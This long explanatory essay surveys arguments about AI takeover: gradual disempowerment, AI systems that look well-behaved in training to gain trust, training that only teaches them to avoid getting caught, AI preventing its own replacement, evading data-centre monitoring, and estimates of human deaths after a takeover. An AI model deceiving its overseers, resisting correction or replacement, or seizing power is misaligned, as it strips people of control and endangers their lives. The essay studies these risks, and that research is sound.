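Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gives a newer estimate with fewer but faster copies in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases this on the computing clusters that companies were planning for about 2027. A million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of 10 million people, and three million at a hundred times would match Karnofsky's 300 million. But Amodei notes that slow software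 and the physical world could limit how much the extra speed helps. For example, even the fastest copy would have to wait for a laboratory culture to grow.

Running a model has also become a larger part of the cost, because many models now reason at length before they answer, which takes more computation for each task. If each copy needed ten times the computation Karnofsky assumed, his total would fall to 30 million copies. But the world also has far more hardware now. Data from Epoch AI, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, show global AI computing capacity doubling every seven months, or more than tripling every year.

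The least realistic assumption now is that one system acquires every human skill at once, which Karnofsky presented as a simplification. Progress has been uneven. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, yet METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so millions of them might all fail at the same part of a plan. The first AI with a full set of human skills would also enter a world with many slightly weaker systems, which could help people resist it or take its side.

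### Getting what you measure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that a catastrophe would begin with a surprise attack. His *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the fact that trial and error works only for goals people can measure. A company can test thousands of messages to find the one that best persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants.

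AI would make people much better at pursuing measurable goals. Police forces would use it to reduce reported crime, and eventually the easiest way to do so would be to suppress complaints. Companies would use it to raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems grew more complicated, people would need AI to do this too, and that AI would be pursuing measurable goals of its own. Many people would feel that something had gone wrong even as they got richer, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that it had.

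In the second half of the essay, some AI systems seek influence. They perform well in training because good performance earns them trust, so attempts to select systems that seem nice favour those that are best at appearing so. They remain useful until society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. Then a war or natural disaster sets off a chain of failures, and the AI systems no longer have a reason to behave well. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and no system obeys it.

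This gradual route may still be fast. In the LessWrong comments on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that readers had come away thinking its scenario involved no robot armies. Christiano agreed that AI systems would take over by force soon after the events he described, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it was people's last chance to change the outcome.

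Once society depended on AI systems, it would be hard to stop using them. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined society delegating its work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI employees would be strong enough to prevent anyone from replacing them.

### When states and firms stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system sought power. They think economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well mainly because they cannot function without humans. Voting and consumer choice also matter, but their influence depends partly on people's ability to strike, refuse orders or stop paying taxes.

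In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Companies need workers, and because workers spend their wages, companies make what workers want to buy. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to rivals without it.

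States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to one funded by oil. Governments with large oil revenues depend less on their citizens, tend to be less responsive to them, and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Automated police and soldiers would also obey orders that humans might refuse, as in Forethought's coup scenarios.

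Culture has had a similar safeguard, since an idea that ruins its believers usually dies out with them. AI systems could keep such an idea alive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads through machines. "Sydney" was a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting.

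Fixing one of these systems can weaken another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could buy what they needed. But they would depend entirely on a government that no longer needed money from them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people are comfortable but have little say, from an extreme one in which AI outbids them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities.

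Every AI system in this account could be doing what its user asked. If so, the outcome counts as misaligned AI only in a loose sense, because the failure is in how institutions work. It becomes a clear case if the systems making the decisions also have aims that nobody intended.

### Objections to the gradual route

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, argues that losing wages is different from losing wealth. Some people own companies, land and shares, and AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital. If they did, competition between copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Human consumers would then still have the money to decide what kind of culture was worth producing.

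This objection applies only to people who own something, as its author accepts. Most people could still lose nearly all their influence, but to other humans rather than to AI. The author therefore asks in the notes how the few dozen people in charge of leading governments and AI companies would lose power too. If alignment worked, truthful AI advisers would warn them, and a group that small should be able to reach an agreement. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe caused by misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

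The notes also describe the most plausible way the scenario could still happen. In this version, about 20 companies in several rival blocs sell AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term risks. People who rely on it get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as the view that an AI's own projects are a perfectly good use of resources. Some people insist on truthful AI, but they start fewer companies and control a shrinking share of the economy. This version requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power.

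Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that societies do not slide towards disaster without resisting. The feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all make matters worse, and Jedlička thinks they leave out the movements, conflicts and changes of attitude that have redirected earlier technologies. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause it to fail, and the belief that AI is about to take over could cause an upheaval long before any AI could cause one.

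Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it is only partly reassuring. A mass movement might force governments to keep people in important roles, but severe conflict could also be the kind of shock Christiano fears, because it would distract the people watching the AI systems and push governments to rely more on those systems.

The argument for gradual disempowerment is most convincing as an explanation of how most people could lose influence. It seems that AI, rather than a human elite, would end up in charge only if the systems were also misaligned.

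### Warnings, correction and competition

Carlsmith expects that weaker systems would probably misbehave before any system could take over, and that people would respond, but he does not think their response would necessarily solve the problem. People can recognise a danger without knowing how to remove it, and a company that fears its rivals may use a system it does not fully trust.

Correcting an AI's behavior can also teach it only to avoid getting caught. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) gives the example of an AI that wrecks the server it is running on, and whose developers then train it not to do that again. It may learn to behave well or to avoid anything that people would notice and punish, and Christiano thinks nobody can tell in advance which. In his 2019 essay, he also says that a society good at stopping small failures might never see a medium-sized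 one alarming enough to make it change course.

The July incident raises the same doubt, because the Claude models that behaved better afterwards also recognised tests more often. The incident was still a useful warning because it prompted UK AISI and Anthropic to investigate in detail.

Competition between AI systems could protect people, because a single rogue system would face many others, some of which would oppose it or report it. Christiano agrees, but he compares the situation to a coup, where rebelling is a losing strategy only while each system expects the others to side with humans. A war or a few visible failures could lead the systems to expect each other to rebel instead, which would remove the deterrent. The risk is greatest when the systems share the same flaw, so a variety of AI systems protects people only if their flaws differ too. In Carlsmith's argument, humans could also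 lose all their power without any coordination between AI systems, if many systems each take some of it.

These defences help more against some routes to control than others. If an AI system gains a lead quickly, there is little time for warnings, so protection would have to come mainly from shortages of computing power or an early decision to slow down. Systems with human-level ability need a great deal of hardware, which gives data centre owners a chance to notice unauthorised copies, unless the AI monitoring the data centres is also misaligned.

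The gradual route leaves people the most time to respond. According to the notes on the Alignment Forum, people could deal with its problems as they appeared, with help from AI. But a country that slowed down might fall behind its rivals, and people who were still getting richer might see no reason to slow down. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring people's loss of influence directly, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They say nobody yet has a convincing plan for stopping the process.

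### Could humans and misaligned AI share power?

An AI takeover might be only partial. Shulman imagines a world in which AI systems seize control of the United States and China, while Japan's AI and robot army stay loyal to humans. If no side could defeat the others, human-run and AI-run states might coexist, and deterrence could help keep the peace. Karnofsky thinks a group of AI systems with a secure base could become dangerous enough that humans would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries now.

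Shulman nevertheless suspects that most in-between outcomes are unstable. People whose AI was fairly well aligned would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo earlier mistakes, while those who had lost the power to undo them would go on to lose nearly everything else. The Alignment Forum notes make a similar argument about research. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment very quickly, so modest misalignment should not last long unless the systems were sabotaging the work or did not care whether it succeeded.

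Unequal growth could also upset a balance of power. Suppose misaligned systems control a tenth of the world's resources and double their holdings every year, while humans control the rest and double theirs every two years. The AI systems would overtake humans in a little over six years without taking anything by force. Human holdings might grow more slowly because people wanted to check what their own AI was doing or spent more of their wealth on living well.

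The two sides could agree to limit their growth or divide territory, like the bargain over deep space in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. That bargain holds while humans have the stronger AI on their side. Without that advantage, humans would need another way to enforce the limits, and they would probably have to rely on AI systems to check whether the other side was complying.

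## What would happen to people after an AI takeover?

After an AI takeover, AI would decide what happens in the world, and people might or might not survive. Many people in the AI industry quote a probability of "doom", but some mean human extinction and others include a wider collapse, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how many people would die in a takeover. He doubts that the answer should change what anyone does about AI, because humans would lose control of the future even if everyone survived. Carl Shulman thinks the answer matters because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He therefore thinks nobody should warn them of near-certain death unless the warning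 is true.

### Why an AI might kill people

An AI might kill people because they threaten it. Even after a takeover, humans could sabotage machinery or build a second superintelligence with different aims. An AI might also kill people as a side effect of industrial expansion, for example by covering the land with factories or producing so much heat that the oceans boil. People could also die in the struggle for control if the AI carried out threats to make governments back down, tried to seize power and failed, or fought other AI systems.

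An AI only slightly more capable than humanity as a whole would have more reason to kill people for its own safety than a far more capable one. Missiles, sabotage and rival AI could still threaten it, and an engineered virus might seem the safest plan once it had enough robots to manage without people. A far more capable AI could protect itself in other ways, but its industrial expansion would be more dangerous because nobody could stop it.

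Greenblatt doubts that a takeover would have to be very bloody. In the comments on his notes, he points out that human coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's population, and that plotters often do best by avoiding bloodshed. One reader objected that coup leaders need people to rule over and an AI would not. Greenblatt replied that killing many people could provoke a stronger response, while an AI that waited could keep gaining power. He thinks the killing in the *AI 2027* ending where the AI kills everyone made almost no difference to whether the takeover succeeded.

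Another reader feared that an AI would start a nuclear war, which its machines might survive better than people would. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, which would still be the worst disaster in history.

### Soares's argument for extinction

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the basic case for expecting extinction in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He considers only an AI that is completely indifferent to people, and asks why it would not leave them alone.

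Soares argues that such an AI would use the Earth's resources as well as those of the rest of the universe, even though the rest of the universe has vastly more energy and matter. It would take anything that yields more energy than collecting it uses, and living things contain a lot of energy. By his rough recollection, burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times the energy that falls on it as sunlight in a day. Even a slight head start from this energy would be useful to an AI with plans for the whole universe, because cosmic expansion keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

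The AI could also kill everyone without touching the Earth. If it surrounded the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, and he expects that killing them would be easier for the AI than watching them forever.

Soares thinks cows survive under human control because we can't yet turn the same matter into something we would like better, so he doesn't share the comfort some people take in their survival. Horse numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, and many of the remaining horses are alive because somebody enjoys having them around. An AI that enjoyed having people around would spare them too, but Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

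Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares had left out the most important quantity, which is how much an AI would gain by killing people. He thinks the energy in the biosphere is negligible, and that a powerful AI could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans with less than a trillionth of its resources. Shulman adds that providing several superintelligent AI police officers for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans fed. The argument that an AI would kill people to protect itself is therefore much weaker once it has secured its power.

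### What sparing people would cost

The cost of leaving the Earth its sunlight is easy to work out. The Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. At the Earth's distance d from the Sun, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

R²/(4d²) = (6.4 × 10⁶)²/(4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in two billion.

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts, roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food and running shelters would take more energy, but people could still survive on a small fraction of that sunlight.

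An AI that plans to settle the universe would lose more from delay than from lost sunlight. Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, then pause while it moved people into them. He estimates that such a delay would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping the Earth habitable would take more, but probably still less than a billionth.

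Christiano gives a similar range, from one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole species.

The resources needed to spare humanity look much larger in absolute terms. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, puts the number of galaxies that Earth-based civilisation could reach at about four billion. A billionth of that is four galaxies, each with roughly a hundred billion stars. Depending on how its preferences work, an AI deciding whether to spare humanity might see this as a trivial share of its resources or as an enormous number of stars.

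### Would an AI pay it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argues that even if sparing the Earth took very little of a superintelligence's resources, that wouldn't show it would do so. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he compares the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't do it without a reason. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that Arnault gives money to good causes, but says that whether he would spend $77 on something depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

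The benefits of trade don't guarantee that an AI would have a reason to keep people alive. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the work that the less productive country needs to supply itself with hot dogs and buns from 50 hours to 45, and the more productive country's from 26 hours to 25. But the calculation assumes that both countries will go on existing, so it doesn't compare trading with a country to taking its land. Horses could still do some useful work after cars arrived, but that work didn't always cover the cost of their hay.

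Yudkowsky also considers whether an AI might be satisfied with a small amount of energy and leave the rest. He thinks developers would see such an AI as a failure and build a more ambitious one, because they want systems that keep working on hard problems. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor to save itself effort. These arguments make it unlikely that every powerful AI would be easily satisfied, but they don't show that the ambitious ones would have no concern for people.

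Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that a completely indifferent AI would not spend even a trillionth of its resources on keeping humans alive, but they disagree about how likely complete indifference is. Christiano expects AI systems to acquire messy preferences, as people do. Humans spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and honouring gods they doubt exist. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would not care at all about the civilisation that made it.

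This is a good reason to doubt that extinction is nearly certain. But slight concern might not be enough, even if sparing people takes very few resources. A reader of Greenblatt's notes gives the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly preferred a world with people in it might likewise find a better use for every galaxy. Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of concern, where an agent sets aside a tiny share of its resources however rich it becomes. Many people would refuse to wipe out an alien species even to gain a galaxy. We don't know whether AI systems would share that attitude, and the fact that sparing people would take few resources doesn't help answer that question.

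An AI with the right kind of concern might still fail to act on it. If it were impatient, it could see a month's delay as a serious loss. If it were competing with other AI systems, a few days' lead could win it a much larger share of the universe, even though the AI systems as a group would gain almost nothing by hurrying. Christiano considers conflict of this kind between AI systems the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Greenblatt adds that people and organisations hardly ever act on their smallest priorities, and an AI might not either.

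### Caring in the wrong way

Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI that cares a little about people might not give them even a little of what they want. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, so the first person to wish for humanity's destruction would get it. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

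Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might still change us. They are responding to the hope that an AI would protect humans as we protect endangered species. They suspect that even keen conservationists, if they had the power, would remove parasites that cause agony and mosquitoes that kill children. Soares therefore considers it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but expects it to build its own improved version.

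Their examples show many ways concern can go wrong, but not how likely each is. Thorstad points out that language models are good at working out what people mean, which makes some of the stranger misunderstandings less likely. Soares answers that this skill is weak evidence of whether a model cares, and Mythos 5's conduct in the July incident somewhat supports his doubt.

### Buyers for humanity

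An AI that did not care about people might still keep them alive if it expected to meet aliens who would trade something for living humans, or at least think better of an AI that had spared them. Some writers also take seriously the possibility that it would spare people as part of an acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate cooperate because each can work out what the other would do.

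Christiano suggests one reason an AI that took over might spare people. Humans who kept control of their own part of reality could run simulations of AI systems that believe they have defeated humanity, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that had really won could not rule out being in such a simulation, so it might spare people as a precaution, since doing so would take few of its resources.

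Greenblatt gives trade slightly more weight than kindness. In a later comment, he put the chance that AI systems would care enough by themselves at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give them enough reason at about 75%, provided they care about such trade and nobody offers more for something else. He accepts that the estimates are linked, since both depend partly on how common concern for weaker beings is.

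Alien buyers might want something other than living people. A critic in the same discussion argues that some would prefer a perfect frozen copy of humanity to a living population that had spent millions of years in confinement. Storing scans of everyone's brain would also let an AI wait for the best offer. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but most people would not call that survival.

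### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt estimates that if an AI takeover happens, about 50% of living people would die in expectation, and the chance of literal extinction is about 25%. The 50% figure is an average across possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are, not a prediction that half of humanity would die.

These numbers depend on Greenblatt's definitions. A takeover means that misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power by means other than honest trade with humans. Death includes changing someone against their will into a very different person, and uploading someone who would object to it even after reflection. Extinction means that every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He would not count it as extinction if people willingly became digital or knowingly chose to die out.

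He builds the estimate from three causes, starting with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AI systems have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, or about 70%. After allowing for stronger motives and for AI systems that do not want to expand quickly, he arrives at about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity.

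| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| A desire to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people in expectation |

Together, these causes give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds about 26 percentage points (0.75 × 0.35). The total expected share of people who die is about 50%.

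Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. He was somewhat more pessimistic in the later discussion, where he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35% and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If the 25% covers expansion alone, his overall estimate of the chance of extinction would now be higher than it was in the notes.

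### How others answer the same question

The estimate depends heavily on the 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. A reader who commented on the notes agreed with much of the reasoning but put that chance at no more than 10–15%. Using 12.5% in Greenblatt's first calculation reduces the chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient from about 70% to 10%. Extinction then becomes the most likely outcome, even with the same assumptions about the resources needed to spare people and the dangers of war.

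Christiano, whose estimate is closer to Greenblatt's, thinks there is about a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. They accept that people might survive, but write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save him.

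Another critic expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over, and thinks the result would probably be either a few deaths or near-total extinction. The critic argues that people would fight back if they saw that the oceans were about to boil. Either they would defeat the AI early, or it would destroy the armies, hospitals and power grids that kept everyone else alive. The critic compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

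The comparison is loose, since people spread across the world would not all suffer the same impact. The 89% also seems to depend on what the critic counts as a takeover. The critic gives a 29% chance that AI kills nearly everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in captivity, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If only the first two outcomes count as takeovers, and the second kills half of humanity on average, the expected share of people killed in a takeover is (29 + 4)/37, or 89%. Counting takeovers that kill fewer than 1% of people would lower the figure. But the point about resistance is good, because Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion mostly assumes that the AI has already secured its power.

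### Survival without power

The kinds of survival that would take the fewest resources would be grim. An AI could destroy the biosphere and keep people in shelters, or upload them and run the copies. It could also store the copies and never run them, which Greenblatt counts as death. He thinks that once an AI had accepted the delay, keeping people physically alive would take few resources beyond those needed to upload them, so an AI that cared about their wishes would probably do it. His critics expect an AI to be less respectful and think it might upload people without asking, on the grounds that most of them would come to approve.

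An AI might instead reserve a territory for people, such as the Earth with its sunlight, a converted asteroid, or a whole star. Greenblatt calculates that the AI would lose far less by giving humanity a star for good than it would from the initial delay, at least if it is patient and doesn't particularly want nearby resources. People in such a territory might govern their own affairs, but the AI would presumably stop them from building anything that could challenge it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of future a terrarium, and doubt that people would get even that.

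*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues for a more comfortable outcome. Humans often treat animals badly to get something from them, such as meat. A mature superintelligence would not need anything from people, so it would have no comparable reason to make them suffer. It would also have the technology to give them excellent lives using very few resources. The essay assumes that training on human writing leaves AI systems with about as much goodwill towards people as we would feel towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us would not want such a civilisation to die out if we could save it safely and with few resources.

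People in this future could be healthy, safe and free to live as they liked, but they would have no say in what happened beyond their allotment. They also could not become minds as powerful as the AI systems in charge, because that would take more matter than they had. In the very distant future, when energy runs short everywhere, a small allotment would limit how many people could live and for how long.

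A reader of the essay objected that this outcome requires AI systems to value people by just the right amount. If they valued people slightly less than other uses of the same resources, people would die out, quickly or slowly, and if they valued people slightly more, they would give human opinions some weight and share power. Greenblatt's distinction between kinds of concern partly answers this, since an AI that always set aside a fixed, tiny share of its wealth for people would keep them alive without ever giving them influence.

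## Would a future run by misaligned AI be worse than the alternatives?

People might survive an AI takeover and even live well, but they would have no say in most of what happened next. Whether this would be a disaster depends on what the AI systems did with the rest of the universe and what humans would have done with it instead. Most writers who worry about misaligned AI expect a future it controls to be far worse than one humans control, but that judgement depends on disputed views about what makes a future good. Some of these writers also think a few humans seizing power could do even more harm than misaligned AI.

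### Why losing control might be a catastrophe

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith gave a 95% chance that the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, if it happened because AI systems sought power in ways nobody intended. He was more confident of this step than of any other in his argument.

The lack of intention is central to the case that such a future would be worse. If people chose to hand power to AI systems, they could first examine the systems' aims and refuse if they disliked them. In an unintended takeover, nobody has chosen those aims, the systems pursue them over human objections, and nobody can correct the mistake afterwards. A good future would then be a matter of luck, unless something about AI systems made good aims likely.

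Carlsmith's example of a chess program built to lose is an objection to the hope that all intelligent minds would converge on good aims. A more modest hope is that training on an enormous amount of human writing might give a language model aims similar to the ones its developers wanted, even if it doesn't acquire exactly those.

Alignment might also partly succeed. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales mentions that developers might control a system's goals well enough to give it some minimal respect for humans. Training might also leave a system with firm rules about the means it uses, even if its final goal was wrong. But a system with a firm rule against harming people would be less likely to take over, so the systems that did take over would tend to lack one.

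Losing control to AI isn't always bad. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI. Carlsmith could agree, because he objects to humans losing power by accident but not to their sharing it deliberately.

### How much would people lose?

Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. *Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A good basketball coach has power over the team but doesn't dominate it, because the players consent and the coach uses that power for their benefit. *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or form relationships. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

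People could suffer one of these without the others. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. Humanity has almost no say in what happens in the galaxy, but people on Earth still run their own affairs and live well. This could happen if the AI systems cared slightly about humans, or if humans kept weapons so destructive that taking the Earth wasn't worth the risk.

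Bales mostly leaves open how bad each kind of disempowerment would be, so he doesn't claim that this outcome would be acceptable. He suggests that the answer depends partly on whether the AI civilisation was morally desirable and whether morality is "insatiable", meaning that it requires us to devote vast resources to doing good whenever we can. If it is, using the galaxy for worthless projects would be an enormous loss even if everyone on Earth was happy. But someone who thinks it is enough for humans to go on living well might not call this a catastrophe.

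It also matters who loses power. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it.

The more extreme kinds of disempowerment require stronger assumptions about AI. Control of civilisation is of no use to a system whose only goal is to give advice on one share trade in the next minute, but it might be very useful to one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or methods. AI systems would also have little reason to rule people directly unless they were strong enough to do it but still needed human labour or had to guard against human resistance. Even then, trading with people might be safer for them than using force. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one accepts the assumptions Bostrom and Yudkowsky make about AI, but he considers the evidence for those assumptions speculative.

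### Would AI systems be good successors?

In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), Christiano asks which AI systems we should be happy to see inherit the future, even if nobody has aligned them with human wishes. He separates two easily confused properties. An AI might be able to suffer or flourish, so that we ought to care how its life goes, and it might have preferences that we would think it good to satisfy. A conscious AI could lack good preferences and use the whole universe for something worthless.

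Christiano thinks the preferences matter more in the long run, because they determine what the AI builds. An AI that wanted something we didn't value might create some happy minds as a side effect, but he doubts this would produce much happiness, because nothing would be aiming for it.

He wrote the essay partly in reply to people who feel we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thinks they are comparing AI to children, when comparing it to companies would be just as accurate. In a passage quoted in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing its own strange version of profit.

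Some unaligned successors might still be good ones. Christiano illustrates this with a plan he admits is implausible. Researchers simulate the Earth repeatedly until evolution produces a new civilisation. When its members are almost as advanced as we are, the researchers show them the real world and let them take over. Nobody would have designed these beings to share our values, but their history would resemble ours, and many people might prefer them to a serious risk of extinction.

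Christiano also finds the golden rule compelling here. If we would want another civilisation to give us a chance in such a situation, perhaps we should give one to others. To avoid being exploited, we could hand over control only to a civilisation that would probably do the same for someone else. A reader replied that predicting how aliens would behave might be as hard as aligning an AI. Another suspected that we would approve of a successor only if its values were already close enough to ours, which would settle the question.

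Even if we knew how to build a good unaligned successor, Christiano would strongly prefer to build aligned AI. People who controlled an aligned AI could take their time and still decide later to hand over the future, whereas they could not reverse a takeover by an unaligned AI.

Hanson, who wrote *The Age of Em*, is more willing to welcome AI successors. He sees AI systems as humanity's descendants, and points out that our biological descendants would also develop strange values and eventually replace us. He thinks much of the fear of AI is a fear of change, and that the distant human future would trouble us just as much if we pictured it clearly. Forethought similarly argues that values will shift dramatically over long periods whether or not AI shapes the future, so values that seem alien to us aren't a drawback specific to a future shaped by AI.

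The comparison with children is weaker on how values change. Each human generation usually passes on much of what it cares about, and younger people can argue with their parents about the rest. A misaligned AI could start out with aims that nobody had ever held, and could prevent any further argument. Human descendants might drift just as far from our values, but they would have many chances to notice that something had gone wrong.

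### The case for impartiality

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* goes further than Christiano and doubts that aligned AI would lead to a better universe at all. It starts from total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total wellbeing of all beings. On this view, a satisfied AI counts as much as an equally satisfied human, so making AI systems share human preferences is valuable only if it increases total wellbeing.

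One way it could do so is by making future minds more likely to be conscious. The essay argues that consciousness may be quite common among complex minds. Octopuses are probably conscious, but their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm, so consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a misaligned AI might do so the same way as an aligned one.

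The essay also argues that a pointless goal can lead to real satisfaction. A luxury watch isn't of great moral importance, but someone who longs for one may enjoy getting it. A conscious AI might enjoy making paperclips in the same way.

Humans, meanwhile, aren't trying very hard to fill the universe with happy beings. According to the essay, people with aligned AI would probably spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. A strict utilitarian might want to replace wild nature with data centres full of happy minds, but many people would rather preserve it. The essay therefore presents it as plausible that alignment work is roughly neutral from a total utilitarian perspective.

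This argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that AI systems can't matter morally, but it is less convincing as a defence of whatever they would do with the universe. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would create only as many minds as it needed for that, and would turn the remaining matter into paperclips. Some humans want to create large numbers of happy lives, and they might get much of what they want even as a small minority. Forethought suggests a bargain in which present human values govern the space around us, while people devote distant regions to producing as much value as possible. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so they might agree to this in return for something closer to home.

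Two other moral starting points lead the essay to different conclusions. If the survival of the human species is what matters, preventing an AI takeover that would end in extinction is very important, and so is slowing AI down if that helps. The author rejects this view as a kind of favouritism towards our species. The view would allow us to delay a cure for ageing by a century, letting billions of people die, to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

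If what matters is the welfare of people alive now or soon, alignment is clearly valuable because it would help keep them alive. But delaying advanced AI would mean that many of them die before they could benefit from it.

### The risk of vast suffering

A universe full of paperclips would be better than one full of misery. In a 2017 paper on risks of astronomical suffering, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor explain how a superintelligence could cause enormous suffering without having that as a goal.

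Pain seems to have evolved because it guides animals' behaviour, and it might be the simplest way to guide it. A superintelligence that needed robots or software agents to work for it might give them the ability to feel pain if this made them more efficient. Humans evolved some empathy for one another, but a superintelligence with no equals might have no reason to develop any. If it was indifferent to its workers' suffering, it would reduce that suffering only when doing so served its goals.

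The size of the danger depends on what kinds of system can suffer. An indifferent AI might create huge numbers of suffering minds by accident if very simple programs can suffer, but such minds could be much rarer if suffering requires a system to represent itself in a particular way. Nobody knows which is true. The possibility that consciousness is common makes both a happy AI civilisation and a miserable one easier to imagine.

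Humans could also create suffering on this scale. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that a morally acceptable path for AI must avoid both misaligned systems that threaten humanity and the mistreatment of systems that deserve moral consideration. A society whose AI obeyed every order could still run data centres full of suffering AI workers. But some of its citizens would probably object, as some people object to factory farming today, and they might persuade the others.

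### What would replace humanity?

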